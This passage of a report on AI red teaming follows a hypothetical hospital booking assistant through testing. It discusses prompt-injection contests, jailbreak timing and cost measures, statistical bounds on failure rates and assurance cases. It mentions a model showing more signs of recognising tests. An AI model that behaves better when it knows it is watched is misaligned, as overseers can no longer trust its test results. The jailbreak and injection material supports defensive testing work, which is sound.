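Contests buy a lot of human effort for the money. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that contestants broke every model in the late-2025 Arena. The prize money averaged about $86 for each of the 464 contestants, or 15 cents per attempt, not counting the cost of running the models and checking the results. But not every contestant wins money. Microsoft's contest paid $4,000, $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000 to the top four teams and nothing to the rest.

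Some people presumably enter for practice or to build a reputation. Gray Swan promotes the weekly challenges on its *Proving Ground* page as training for its larger contests and as a way to get hired for security work.

The Arena is now a regular event, and Reflection lists rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Repeated rounds let organisers test new models against people who have learned from earlier rounds. NIST, the US standards institute, sees such contests as a way to assess how secure AI systems are under adversarial pressure. But contestants pursue set goals, so a contest on the hospital's assistant might produce fifty ways to steal a booking code without anyone noticing a false confirmation.

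A bounty can give outsiders more say over what to look for. OpenAI's *Safety Bug Bounty* accepts reports of serious safety risks or abuse, such as planted text that reliably takes over another person's agent, even when they do not count as security flaws. According to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026), OpenAI raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws to nearly $172,000 in November 2026. That is more than four times the total prize fund of the late-2025 Arena.

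Gray Swan has combined the two formats in a three-week public bounty for prompt injections against agents running in the same software that companies use in practice. Reflection, one of several AI developers sponsoring the bounty, describes it as the largest and most realistic AI red-teaming challenge so far. The bounty was still running when Reflection published its report in November 2026.

### People from affected communities

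Members of a targeted group can recognise harms that outsiders miss, as Google DeepMind's STAR study found for hate speech. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues reviewed earlier research and concluded that safety tests often leave out affected communities or include them only for show. An organisation may ask people for their views and still make every decision itself.

Testers also need data that reflects how people write. Most red-teaming datasets are in English and come from institutions in the Global North. One study that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite compared language models' responses to prompts in African American English and Standard American English. The models attached more negative stereotypes to speakers of African American English, gave them less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases. Testers who wrote only in Standard American English would never see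 this bias. The hospital could check whether patients who write in dialect get the same appointments as everyone else.

Professionals who serve a community cannot fully stand in for its members. One interviewee in *Organization Matters* worked on an AI system for psychological therapy. Psychologists had advised the team, but the standard questionnaires these psychologists knew from clinics left many users confused or dissatisfied when an AI asked the questions. The team eventually shortened the questionnaires.

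### One exercise on the hospital's assistant

Suppose the hospital has three months before launch and enough money for ten testers to attend two three-hour sessions.

Its first job is to write a threat model and decide which harms to leave out. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from a harm and working backwards to the ways it could happen. Their team describes each case in terms of the system, the person involved, the methods, the weakness and the impact. One of the hospital's cases might be the estranged relative, who poses as the patient, learns an appointment time because the assistant does not check who is asking, and waits outside the clinic.

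The person in a threat model does not have to be hostile. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when an ordinary user triggers it by accident than when an attacker forces it. The hospital therefore includes the man with chest pain in its threat model, but it leaves out forged prescriptions because the assistant cannot issue prescriptions.

Next the hospital chooses its testers and decides whose knowledge it can do without. It picks two security specialists, two receptionists, a nurse and five patients, including one who is deaf and one who speaks mainly Polish. A program will handle the doctored referral letters. None of the ten testers has a learning disability, which the hospital records as a gap.

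The hospital then has to decide which version to test. Ahmad and colleagues describe the trade-off. An early version without safeguards shows what the model can do, but its failures may no longer matter by launch. Testing after release shows how the whole system behaves, but by then users have already been exposed to its faults. The hospital chooses a nearly finished version that it still has time to change, and connects it to a copy of the booking system filled with made-up patient records.

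The testers use the same web page that patients will use. The two security specialists also get a direct connection for running scripts. Written rules give all ten testers permission to attack the copy, forbid them to touch the live system, and name someone to call if they find a flaw that could affect real patients.

When writing the instructions, the hospital has to decide how much to tell the testers. Narrow instructions make results easier to compare, while open ones leave more room for unexpected findings. The wording can also change how often attacks succeed. Ahmad and colleagues give testers open instructions when looking for new risks, and set topics and threat models for more structured tests. The hospital uses both approaches, letting testers try anything in the first session and having each take a role from the threat model in the second.

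During the sessions, the organisers have to decide when a tester should stop pursuing one problem and move on. A receptionist who notices something odd should be free to abandon her assigned part and follow it up. The organisers also have to decide when to end the whole exercise. The rules of Microsoft's contest let the organisers extend it if fewer than four teams had solved at least a tenth of the levels.

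The hospital's testers also repeat any attempt that produces a failure, because the assistant may answer differently next time. When Microsoft's red team checked an image generator for gender bias, it sent each request 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand.

Testers need to record enough for someone else to reproduce a problem. Ahmad and colleagues usually ask for the conversation, the type of problem, a risk level and the reasons for that level. For the hospital's assistant, the record also has to include what happened in the booking system. One report might look like this.

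| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | Test version 9, with a copy of the booking system |
| Tester's part | A parent who has booked for two children |
| Conversation | Full text attached |
| What the assistant told the parent | It had cancelled the younger child's appointment |
| What the booking system showed | The older child's appointment had gone |
| Repeats | Same result in 3 of 10 tries |
| Risk level | High |
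| Reason | Neither the family nor the clinic would notice before the day |

The hospital has to decide which reports describe the same problem and which problems to fix first. Suppose the testers file 64 reports. In 41 of them, the assistant gives advice about drug doses after the same trick, which one tester showed the others. Another 22 cover six different problems. In the last report, the assistant offers a patient with chest pain an appointment on Thursday. The nurse ranks the chest pain first, even though the drug advice has the most reports.

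The same thing happens on a much larger scale in automated testing. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated thousands of times, and that training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack. The hospital should therefore group its findings by cause before it counts them or gives them to its supplier for training.

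Some findings don't fit any existing rule. At OpenAI, staff then have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave. The hospital faces this choice when a patient reports that the assistant called her "non-compliant" for missing two appointments. No rule forbids the word, so a manager has to decide whether to write one.

Developers have to choose where to fix a problem. The supplier could instruct the model to be more careful with siblings, but it would be more reliable for the software to show the parent the child's name and appointment time from the booking system and ask for confirmation before cancelling anything. Some problems need more than one fix. After Microsoft's red team found the outdated component in the video service, the service's developers updated it and cut it off from the company's network.

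Somebody also has to be responsible for each repair. Microsoft's red team only finds risks, and the product teams have the staff and money to fix them. At the hospital, the supplier might fix the software while the clinic's managers rewrite the emergency rule.

Before retesting, the hospital has to decide what result would be good enough to launch. The testers then repeat the original attempts, try variations, and make some ordinary bookings, since an assistant that refuses every cancellation would pass the first two checks. Microsoft went through several rounds of attack and repair with its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can create a new risk, so continuing to attack while making repairs may work better than testing once.

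The hospital can also turn its findings into an automated test that it runs whenever the supplier changes the model. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3 by giving GPT-4 its red teamers' requests as examples and having it generate many more. Reusing findings spreads the cost of human testing.

### When managers do not want to hear the results

This sequence works only if the people in charge want to know about problems. *Organization Matters* describes organisations where they often did not. It draws on interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. The first two interviews served to improve the questions, so the formal study covers the other 15. Six of those worked on AI risks inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside testing firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had less than a year's experience of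 red teaming.

According to the researchers, red teaming often began only after developers had built the software (11 cases), and sometimes just before its release (4 cases). By then, a serious finding meant expensive changes and a missed launch date. One interviewee's team, testing weather prediction software, found that the team could shut off the sensors that supplied the AI with data. The team also produced fake reports of disasters. Managers at first thought these might make good publicity, but later furiously ordered the attacks to stop. The developers defending the system had no way to fix the underlying flaw. Another interviewee recalled that his boss hinted on the fifth day of testing that the defenders ought to win.

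Few of the red teamers drew on research about users. When the researchers asked whom they were protecting, one answered teenagers, another said people who easily believe others, and a third named only the customers of her company's shopping platform. One interviewee, however, described a company that recruited aggressive users as attackers, and a survey suggesting that older people who get false information from such a system are unlikely to trust it again. The hospital would lose much of the benefit of its assistant if a false confirmation led older patients to go back to phoning.

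In traditional exercises, a red team attacks and a blue team defends. Several interviewees did both jobs. One read about new threats, ran simulated attacks and wrote up improvements for other departments. A tester who understands the defences can suggest more practical fixes, but may also become predictable. Another interviewee said that red teamers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for the weaknesses the developers expect.

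Where the teams were separate, the red team was usually smaller and more junior. One government project had six junior red teamers and 17 senior engineers. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Such teams may find it hard to insist on delaying a launch.

Some exercises had very narrow goals. One expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and tried to make a government chatbot repeat them. An engineer at a shopping company described a policy of being "the second least" compliant company on AI safety, since regulators would probably go after somebody else. Such testing can satisfy a regulator while leaving most harms unexamined.

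Eleven of the 15 had high hopes for automated red teaming but did not rely on the tools they had, which they said were inaccurate, performed poorly or did not fit their work. This is weak evidence that people are still needed as attackers, because the study came out in 2025, before GPT-Red, and describes only the tools available to those teams. One interviewee did use ChatGPT to rewrite false news stories in many versions, and his whole team adopted the method. Microsoft's red team had already moved from fully manual testing to testing with automated support, using its own free toolkit, PyRIT.

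The researchers found some interviewees through earlier ones, and all the interviews took place in one country, so the study can't show how common these problems are. But it shows how an exercise with capable testers can fail because of the organisation around it. The researchers recommend red teaming throughout development, when changes are cheaper, and combining it with research on both vulnerable and malicious users. The hospital could start by letting its red team report findings directly to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

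### What the work does to testers

A red teamer may spend the day reading threats, abuse or descriptions of suicide, or looking at violent and sexual images. The job can also involve playing someone who wants such material. To test whether the hospital's assistant would help a stalker, the tester has to think like a stalker and keep trying when the assistant refuses. Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an adversary and handling harmful content can cause psychological harm, and they are particularly concerned about testers from marginalised groups. These testers may be handling attacks on people like themselves.

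Much of the evidence comes from related jobs. Zhang and colleagues point to studies in which repeated exposure to such content harmed crowdworkers and content moderators, the people who remove harmful posts from social media. *Organization Matters* cites reports of post-traumatic stress disorder among moderators in poorer countries. Red teamers probably face similar risks, but the jobs differ. Red teamers often have to produce the material themselves, which moderators usually do not. However, a specialist who tests for two days will see far less of it than a full-time moderator.

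The interviews are more direct evidence, although they cover few people. One red teamer compared labelling harmful content to sitting through a psychological experiment for an hour or two. Another described feeling responsible for colleagues' distress. A woman who worked on detecting AI-generated pornography said a male colleague had left after the work affected his sex life. Her managers gradually gave the task to women, whom they saw as more stable and less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one team, but it shows how an employer can respond to harm by moving it to other staff.

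Most of the interviewees' companies offered no formal psychological support. One interviewee said that staff had to look after their own mental health. Ahmad and colleagues propose mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that testers need to be able to step away from the material when necessary. These precautions are sensible, but neither paper measures how well they work. Consent also means little if a tester fears losing the job by refusing, so the hospital should let its testers turn down a part without giving a reason, and pay them for the full session if they stop early.

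Organisers may also need to look after people who never signed up to play an attacker. In the test of the therapy system, staff arranged for a counsellor to follow up with users who showed signs of distress. One of the hospital's testers is a nurse, but someone else should have this duty, since she will be busy testing and may need help herself.

Ahmad and colleagues expect better automated red teaming to cut the time people spend reviewing unpleasant content. A program can spare someone hours of role-playing as a stalker, but people still need to check what it finds. At Reflection, the safety team read the rule-breaking conversations that its automated attacker produced. One interviewee in China pointed out that people also have to label harmful content to train the tools meant to protect them. Another said that companies outsource large amounts of this labelling, so some of the exposure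 may move to workers the developer never meets.

Automation can even increase the amount of harmful material that people read. If the hospital's ten testers each make ten attempts an hour, they will make 600 attempts in their two sessions. At the 1 percent failure rate of the overnight run in the earlier example, they would see about six harmful replies between them. A clinician who reads all 387 replies that the automated judge flagged in that run would see 90. She would not have to think up the attacks, but she would read the harmful replies without long stretches of harmless ones in between.

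Whether automation reduces exposure therefore depends on how the hospital organises the review. If 60 of the 90 harmful replies come from the same attack, the clinician can read three or four of them and leave the rest to the program. The hospital can also divide the replies that still need reading among several reviewers and give the worst only to people who have agreed to see them. Automation can reduce exposure only so far, because somebody still has to check a sample of the unflagged replies.

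## What a test result can and cannot show

The hospital's testers found that the assistant sometimes cancels the wrong child's appointment. Suppose they also spend an hour trying to make it reveal another patient's appointments, and fail. The hospital's managers can be much surer of the first result than of the second. The wrong cancellation happened in 3 of 10 repeats, so the version under test certainly has the fault. After the failed attempt, it is still possible that the assistant never leaks appointments, or that it leaks them to anyone who tries something the testers did not think of.

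Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of the successful attacks from the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena on the same models, and many failed the second time. An attack that works half the time still reveals a real flaw. But even a system failure that testers can reproduce does not show how often it will happen in ordinary use, which depends on how often the conditions that trigger it occur.

How much a failed search should reassure them depends on how likely it was to succeed if there was something to find. Let *q* be the probability, before testing, that a flaw exists, and *d* the probability that the testers would find it if it did. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the flaw exists is:

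*q*(1 − *d*) / (*q*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *q*)

If the managers put the probability of such a flaw at 50 percent before the test, and the testers would catch it nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the probability to 9 percent. If the testers would catch it only one time in ten, the probability falls only to 47 percent. The final probability also depends on the initial estimate. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested by late 2025. Someone who therefore starts at 95 percent for a new model should still be at 66 percent after a clean result from testers who would catch the flaw nine times in ten.

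One way to estimate *d* is to plant known flaws and count how many the testers find, as AuditBench did with AI auditors. Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones, so the estimate is rough. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests testing a model both with and without its safeguards. If testers cannot get a dangerous answer even from the unguarded version, their failure against the guarded one is no evidence that the safeguards work. CSET also suggests defining the few things a system may do, instead of listing everything it must not do, so that testers have less to search.

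Replaying old attacks can be a very weak way to search for a model's vulnerabilities. In the reruns by Dziemian and colleagues, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, practically never worked on Opus 4.5. A developer who tests a well-defended model with attacks collected from weak ones will see a success rate near zero, which is very little evidence that the model can resist new attacks.

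### The "security theater" charge

Feffer and colleagues argued in a 2024 survey that treating red teaming as a cure for every possible risk would "verge on security theater", meaning a visible precaution that makes people feel safer without making them much safer. They accepted, however, that companies may use red teaming effectively in private.

Feffer and colleagues feared that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as assurance without saying what it found or fixed. Their evidence came partly from six exercises. All six exposed problematic behaviour, and none led the developer to withhold the model. Only half the developers published examples of the harmful behaviour, and none gave the full cost. They often said too little about their fixes for outsiders to judge whether they had worked. Some testers with limited time kept returning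 to risks where harmful replies were easy to get, so risks that were harder to test may have been missed.

They also found that most of the flaws persisted after researchers published attacks. One exception was a way to make ChatGPT reveal its training data. OpenAI made the attack less likely to work, but only after the paper describing it came out, 90 days after the researchers had told the company.

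The release of all six models is weak evidence for the charge, because a developer who finds a flaw and repairs it may have good reason to go ahead. The exercises also date from the early years of chatbots, and Feffer and colleagues could study only what the organisations had made public. Their stronger point is that, without details of the repairs, outsiders cannot tell a developer who fixed a flaw from one who ignored it. They also argue that a company's own testers may never recommend blocking a release because they have a conflict of interest, while outside testers might recommend it but usually cannot enforce it.

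Feffer and colleagues' own evidence partly answers the charge that red teaming is theatre. In all six cases, red teaming found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, which a purely theatrical exercise would not do. Findings can also change a product. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's admission that both models had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The company then adjusted what the models refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this only partly solved the problem, and OpenAI released the models anyway. But a company only putting on a show would have had little reason to report the decline.

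CSET warns that when a developer promises to "red-team this AI model for safety", many people hear a promise that the model will be safe afterwards. Red teaming indicates how a model might fail but does not guarantee safety, so CSET recommends reading the results as a snapshot of what happened under particular conditions. CSET's article draws on a December 2024 workshop with people from universities, government and industry, so it offers informed opinion and does not measure how often people make this mistake.

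CSET also wants testers to be able to show that one system had a better red-teaming exercise than another. It proposes comparing how much a tester has to change a prompt to get past the safeguards of different versions of a system, for example by counting altered characters or words. This is easy to calculate but probably crude, since the number of words changed may not reflect how much the idea behind the prompt changed.

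Both criticisms concern what people conclude when testers report few or no failures, not whether the failures testers find are real. Some of those conclusions can be checked with arithmetic.

### No failures in 1,000 trials

Suppose the hospital runs a pilot, draws 1,000 conversations from it at random, and has clinicians read them. They find no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)^1000. Setting this chance at 5 percent gives the highest rate that remains plausible after such a result:

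*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

This is called a 95 percent upper bound, and here it is about 0.3 percent. The rule of three, a shortcut that divides 3 by the number of trials, gives nearly the same answer.

If the assistant handles 20,000 conversations a year, a rate of 0.3 percent would mean 60 failures a year. To bring the bound down to one in 100,000, the clinicians would have to read about 300,000 conversations without finding a failure. They would also have to recognise every failure they saw. If they caught only 90 percent of failures, the bound from the original 1,000 conversations would rise to 0.33 percent.

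The formula also works for repeats of a single attempt. Suppose the supplier repairs the cancellation fault and the testers repeat the original conversation ten times without a failure. The upper bound on the failure rate is 26 percent, not far below the original 3 in 10. A hundred repeats without a failure would lower the bound to 3 percent.

The formula does not work for 1,000 attempts by human attackers, because people choose each attempt based on the last answer. A tester who gets a flat refusal may drop an approach, while one who gets a hesitant reply may try 50 variations on it. A thousand attempts could contain only 20 separate ideas, and 20 clean trials give an upper bound of 14 percent. Even that bound would apply only to the kinds of ideas these testers have.

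The testers' attempts are also not a random sample of future use. Most patients will never attack the assistant, so they may see far fewer failures than the testers did. But they may also cause failures that hostile testers do not, for example when a man with chest pain just asks for an appointment. Real attackers may have months instead of an afternoon, and they can share tricks.

Extra trials also cannot correct for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test. According to the OpenAI document that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. The hospital's pilot has an advantage here because its conversations come from real patients.

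A thousand failed attacks may be better evidence of how a system would withstand a determined attacker than a thousand ordinary conversations, because skilled people were trying to cause a failure. But they don't give an upper bound on the failure rate. The testers can only describe their search, for instance by reporting that ten people with ordinary logins tried for six hours each.

### A success rate of half a percent

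In the Arena, 0.5 percent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. At that rate, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 99.3 percent chance (1 − 0.995^1000) of succeeding at least once. A model that resists 199 out of 200 attacks therefore offers little protection against someone who can run automated attacks for a few hours.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which the contest's results contradict. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly over the 37 scenarios. At a 0.5 percent chance per attempt, they should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Contestants could choose where to spend their effort, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

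As an extreme case, suppose that nobody could ever break the other 24. An attacker who would accept any of the 37 outcomes would still be almost certain to succeed within 1,000 attempts. One who needs a particular outcome, picked at random, would have only a 35 percent chance, however many attempts they made. At the hospital, the estranged relative who wants one patient's appointment time may face a hard scenario, while somebody who just wants to embarrass the hospital can look for an easy one.

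Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as measures of security in real use. Contestants' effort was uneven, and they knew more about each conversation than a real attacker would, so the researchers regard the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. They add that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day, which is true if many of those texts are attacks, though most emails and referral letters are not.

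### Successes that keep coming

Dziemian and colleagues also plotted the running total of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. The lines were roughly straight, but would have flattened if contestants had been running out of attacks that worked. Stopping the contest halfway would have roughly halved the number of successful attacks without making any model safer, so that number means little unless the number of attempts is also reported.

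The researchers removed duplicates only when the text was identical, so a contestant who reworded a working attack could add another success each time. The number of distinct flaws may therefore have levelled off early on, while the straight lines kept rising.

The hospital can keep count of both the reports (64) and the problems they covered (eight). If the last hour of testing produced more reports but no new problems, these testers were probably running out of ideas, though a different group might have more.

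### Estimating what nobody found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. Testers can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to roughly estimate how many failures remain in a system after two separate searches.

Suppose people find 40 different failures in an assistant, a program finds 60, and 12 are on both lists. The program found 12 of the people's 40 failures, or 30 percent. If it also found 30 percent of all the failures in the system, its 60 must be 30 percent of the total:

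Total = (40 × 60) / 12 = 200

Between them, the two searches found 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different failures, which leaves an estimated 112 unfound.

The estimate assumes that a failure on the people's list is as likely as any other failure to be on the program's list. The table shows three systems that would all produce the same two lists, and so the same estimate of 200, whether or not that assumption holds.

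| | Failures in the system | People find | Program finds | On both lists | Truly unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equally hard to find | 200 | 40 | 60 | 12 | 112 |
| Both searches favour easy failures | 40 easy, 400 hard | 20 easy, 20 hard | 20 easy, 40 hard | 10 easy, 2 hard | 352 |
| Each search favours a different kind | 60 in conversation, 80 in documents | 30 in conversation, 10 in documents | 12 in conversation, 48 in documents | 6 of each | 52 |

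When both searches favour easy failures, their lists overlap too much, and the program seems to have covered more of the system than it has. It found 30 percent of the people's failures but only 14 percent of all failures, so the estimated total is far too low. The estimate is too high when people and the program favour different kinds of failure, because the lists then overlap too little. If each found only its own kind, the lists would not overlap and the formula would give no estimate.

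Estimating each group separately would give the right total in all three systems. But the hospital would first have to know which failures were hard, and an estimate based on only two shared failures is very unreliable. Chance affects even the estimate from the whole list, which would be 300 with 8 shared failures instead of 12, and 150 with 16.

The method also works only if the hospital has grouped its reports by cause. If it compares the wording of the attacks instead, it will find few matches and get a huge estimate. Even with good grouping, the estimate leaves out any kind of failure that neither search could find. If nobody tested the assistant in Polish, faults that occur only in Polish are missing from the 112. The figure is more useful as a warning that many faults remain than as a count of them.

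### Expert hours to the first success

AISI's testers had broken every system they tested, so a pass or fail result would not distinguish well-defended systems from poorly defended ones. AISI therefore also measures how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. In one comparison of two leading systems released six months apart, getting the system to answer requests related to biological misuse took 10 minutes for the first and over 7 hours for the second. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to break the first system, but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second.

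Some safeguards can be much easier to break than others, even in the same model. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that it took about 5 hours to break them for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. AISI acknowledges that progress can look rapid or slight depending on which systems and requests it measures. A more capable model isn't necessarily harder to break. In AISI's data, general ability accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation in resistance to attack.

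More recent reported times are also in hours. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's red team at AISI took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. AISI's jailbreaks for GPT-5.6, released later in the year, often took only hours. The difference between six hours for hacking and seven for biology is not evidence that safeguards got weaker, because the requests were different.

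The time an expert needs to develop an attack is easier to relate to a threat model than a success rate is. A prankster may give up after ten minutes, and AISI expects a novice to need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack. But the time to the first success depends partly on luck and on how many people are trying. If an expert has the same chance of success in every hour and needs seven hours on average, ten such experts working separately will get their first success after an average of 42 minutes. Once somebody posts a working jailbreak online, everyone else may need only minutes, as AISI's expert did with the first system.

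Counts of human hours also leave out automated work. The New York Times describes Davies's team using its own program to send thousands of questions to another AI system until it complied. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A figure of seven expert hours could therefore leave out a great deal of computing, and it doesn't establish the minimum time an automated attack would need.

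Measuring the cost of an attack in money avoids some of this, because the figure can include both wages and computing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Under identical conditions, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted.

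However, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) had reported in June, a month before the comparison, that someone had bypassed Fable 5's restrictions on cyberattacks. Both results can be true, because a single bypass may not work reliably, and a model that withstands a test has resisted only the methods and budget the testers used. Testers can fairly record such a result as a minimum, such as "more than $5,000", with a list of what they tried.

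### What testers need to disclose

Feffer and colleagues propose that any published account of red teaming should report at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals the organisers had set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other tests the system went through. Reporting this would address much of the "security theater" charge, but readers would need more information to interpret a success rate.

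A success rate also needs a clear denominator. Contestants in the Arena made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the agent's replies, chose 67,634 of them to submit for judging. The 8,648 that succeeded were 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the lower figure and explain how they counted, but a table that gave only a "success rate" could mean either.

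The definition of success can matter as much. If the Arena had also counted harmful actions that the agent did not hide from the user, the rate would have been about 16 percent instead of 8.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 2 percent instead of 0.5 for Opus 4.5. Definitions need particular care where people disagree about what is harmful. Feffer and colleagues surveyed 104 research papers. They judged that 69 dealt only with disputed risks, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that everyone would reject, such as leaks of private information.

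A model's settings also affect its test results. The Arena's organisers switched off step-by-step reasoning for most models, so the results may not apply to the same models with reasoning on. When the organisers later replayed attacks on Kimi K2, 30 percent worked with reasoning on and 35 percent with it off.

For the hospital, a usable summary might look like this.

| Item | The hospital's entry | Why it matters |
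|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | Version 9, with a copy of the booking system | The result may not hold for the next version |
| Threat model | Patients and relatives with an ordinary login; no forged prescriptions | An attack by a member of staff is a different question |
| Testers and access | Two security specialists with scripts; two receptionists, a nurse and five patients using the web page | Other people might find other failures |
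| Effort and stopping rule | 600 attempts in two three-hour sessions, which ended on schedule | Finding nothing in 600 attempts means more than finding nothing in six |
| Definition of failure | The written rules, plus anything the nurse judged dangerous | A stricter judge would count more failures |
| Results | 64 reports of eight problems; wrong child's appointment cancelled in 3 of 10 repeats | Counting only reports would exaggerate the drug-advice problem |
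| Repairs and retests | The software now asks parents to confirm the child's name; no wrong cancellations in 100 repeats on version 10 | The fault could still occur in up to 3 percent of such conversations |
| Gaps | No tester with a learning disability | Silence here could look like a clean result |

Developers have reasons to withhold some details. CSET mentions commercial secrets and the danger of showing attackers how a company tests its software. Feffer and colleagues add that publishing every attack could overwhelm the people who need to use the results. But they see little risk in publishing what an exercise cost, and they want developers to name important areas they knowingly left untested. The hospital can withhold the wording of the drug-advice trick and still disclose how often it worked, who found it, and whether it worked after the repair.

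## Using test findings in an assurance case

The hospital's summary describes what its testers did and found, but patients want to know whether their records will stay private. Assurance means giving others justified confidence in a claim, such as that the assistant will keep patients' records private. An assurance case puts the reasoning for the claim in writing so that people who did not run the tests can check it.

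*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) describes a framework for assurance cases that the nuclear, aviation and defence industries use widely. It has three parts. A claim is a statement about the system and can be split into subclaims. A claim without support is an assumption. Evidence can come from the design, testing, past experience or formal analysis. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

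If testers made 600 attempts and no record leaked, that result is evidence. The writers of the assurance case must also explain why those testers would probably have found a leak if one was possible.

An assurance case that makes a claim about safety is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is "acceptably safe" in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds scope and objectives to the list of components. Scope matters because an assistant that is safe enough to book scans may not be safe enough to decide who needs a scan urgently.

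### Red teaming and verifiable claims

When Brundage and colleagues wrote, many AI developers had published ethics principles that outsiders could not check. They wanted developers to make verifiable claims instead, which are statements precise enough to be false and which people can support with evidence and arguments. "The assistant will not disclose a patient's record to an unauthorised person" comes much closer to this standard than the vague "The assistant respects privacy", because a single disclosure would refute it.

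"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" (2020) recommended red teaming as one way to support developers' claims about the safety of their systems. The 2023 US executive order on AI later used a similar definition of the term. The paper argued that developers often fail to anticipate the risks of what they build, so they need a way to look for these risks before they can credibly call a system safe.

Brundage and colleagues thought that knowing a developer has a red team could give outsiders more confidence, but only if effective methods exist and the developer demonstrably uses them. They suggested that independent auditors could assess the quality of the red teaming. They also warned that red teamers from different companies who worked together too closely might all adopt the same approach and create a false sense of security. The paper, which grew out of a 2019 workshop, does not test whether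 its proposals increase justified trust.

### A fragment of the hospital's case

Suppose the hospital writes a case for version 10 of the assistant, which patients and relatives will use with ordinary logins. The main claim is that the assistant will not disclose a patient's record to an unauthorised person. A record includes appointment times. Only clinic staff, the patient and anyone the patient wants to manage their appointments are authorised to see a record.

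The main argument is that the assistant cannot disclose a record it cannot fetch. Ordinary software, not the language model, checks the user's login and decides which records the assistant may read, so jailbreaking the assistant should not give it access to any others.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Doubts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant can fetch only records that the login permits | A review of the access controls, and 5,000 requests for other records, all of which the software refused | An old connection to the database skips the check |
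| People who know the defences cannot get around them | Two security specialists with the design documents try for three days and fail | They had too little time, or shared the builders' assumptions |
| A doctored referral letter cannot make the assistant pass a record to an outsider | An automated attacker makes 20,000 attempts in several separate runs, and none succeeds | The attacker misses a kind of attack, or its automated judge misses a leak |
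| The hospital will find out quickly about any leak | A program checks every reply against the list of permitted users and alerts a member of staff | The program misses leaks, or nobody reads the alerts |

The specialists' failure to get past the defences is more informative because they know how the defences work. Testers who don't know how the access controls work may fail only because they never tried the weak point. If the controls are safe only while attackers don't understand them, the hospital needs to know in advance, because a former employee could reveal how they work.

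The automated result depends on the choice of attacks and can vary from run to run. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) warns that an auditor may not be able to reproduce an attack success rate from a single session, and suggests repeating the test. It also recommends separate scores for attacks that suit the application and attacks that don't. If 19,000 of the hospital's 20,000 attempts asked for help with weapons, the clean result would be very little evidence about patient records.

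Monitoring, the subject of the fourth subclaim, may limit the harm from a disclosure and prevent a second one. It does not make the first disclosure less likely, because the assistant has already disclosed the record by the time the program raises an alert.

### How one finding changes the argument

On the third day, one specialist stops attacking the assistant and reads how the booking software decides who can see a record. Patients can name a relative to manage their appointments, but the software never removes the name. The specialist creates a fictional patient who named her husband two years ago and has since left him. She logs in as the husband and asks when his wife's next appointment is, and the assistant tells her.

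This is the estranged relative from the hospital's threat model, and he got the record without using a trick. The main claim is false, even though the software met the first subclaim by returning only a record that the login permitted. The case had relied on an unwritten assumption that the patient still agreed to every name on the list.

The same assumption undermines the other evidence. The automated attacker's judge would have marked the reply as correct because the husband was on the list. The monitoring program uses the same list, so it would not have raised an alert. Another 20,000 attempts would have made the case look stronger without testing the assumption.

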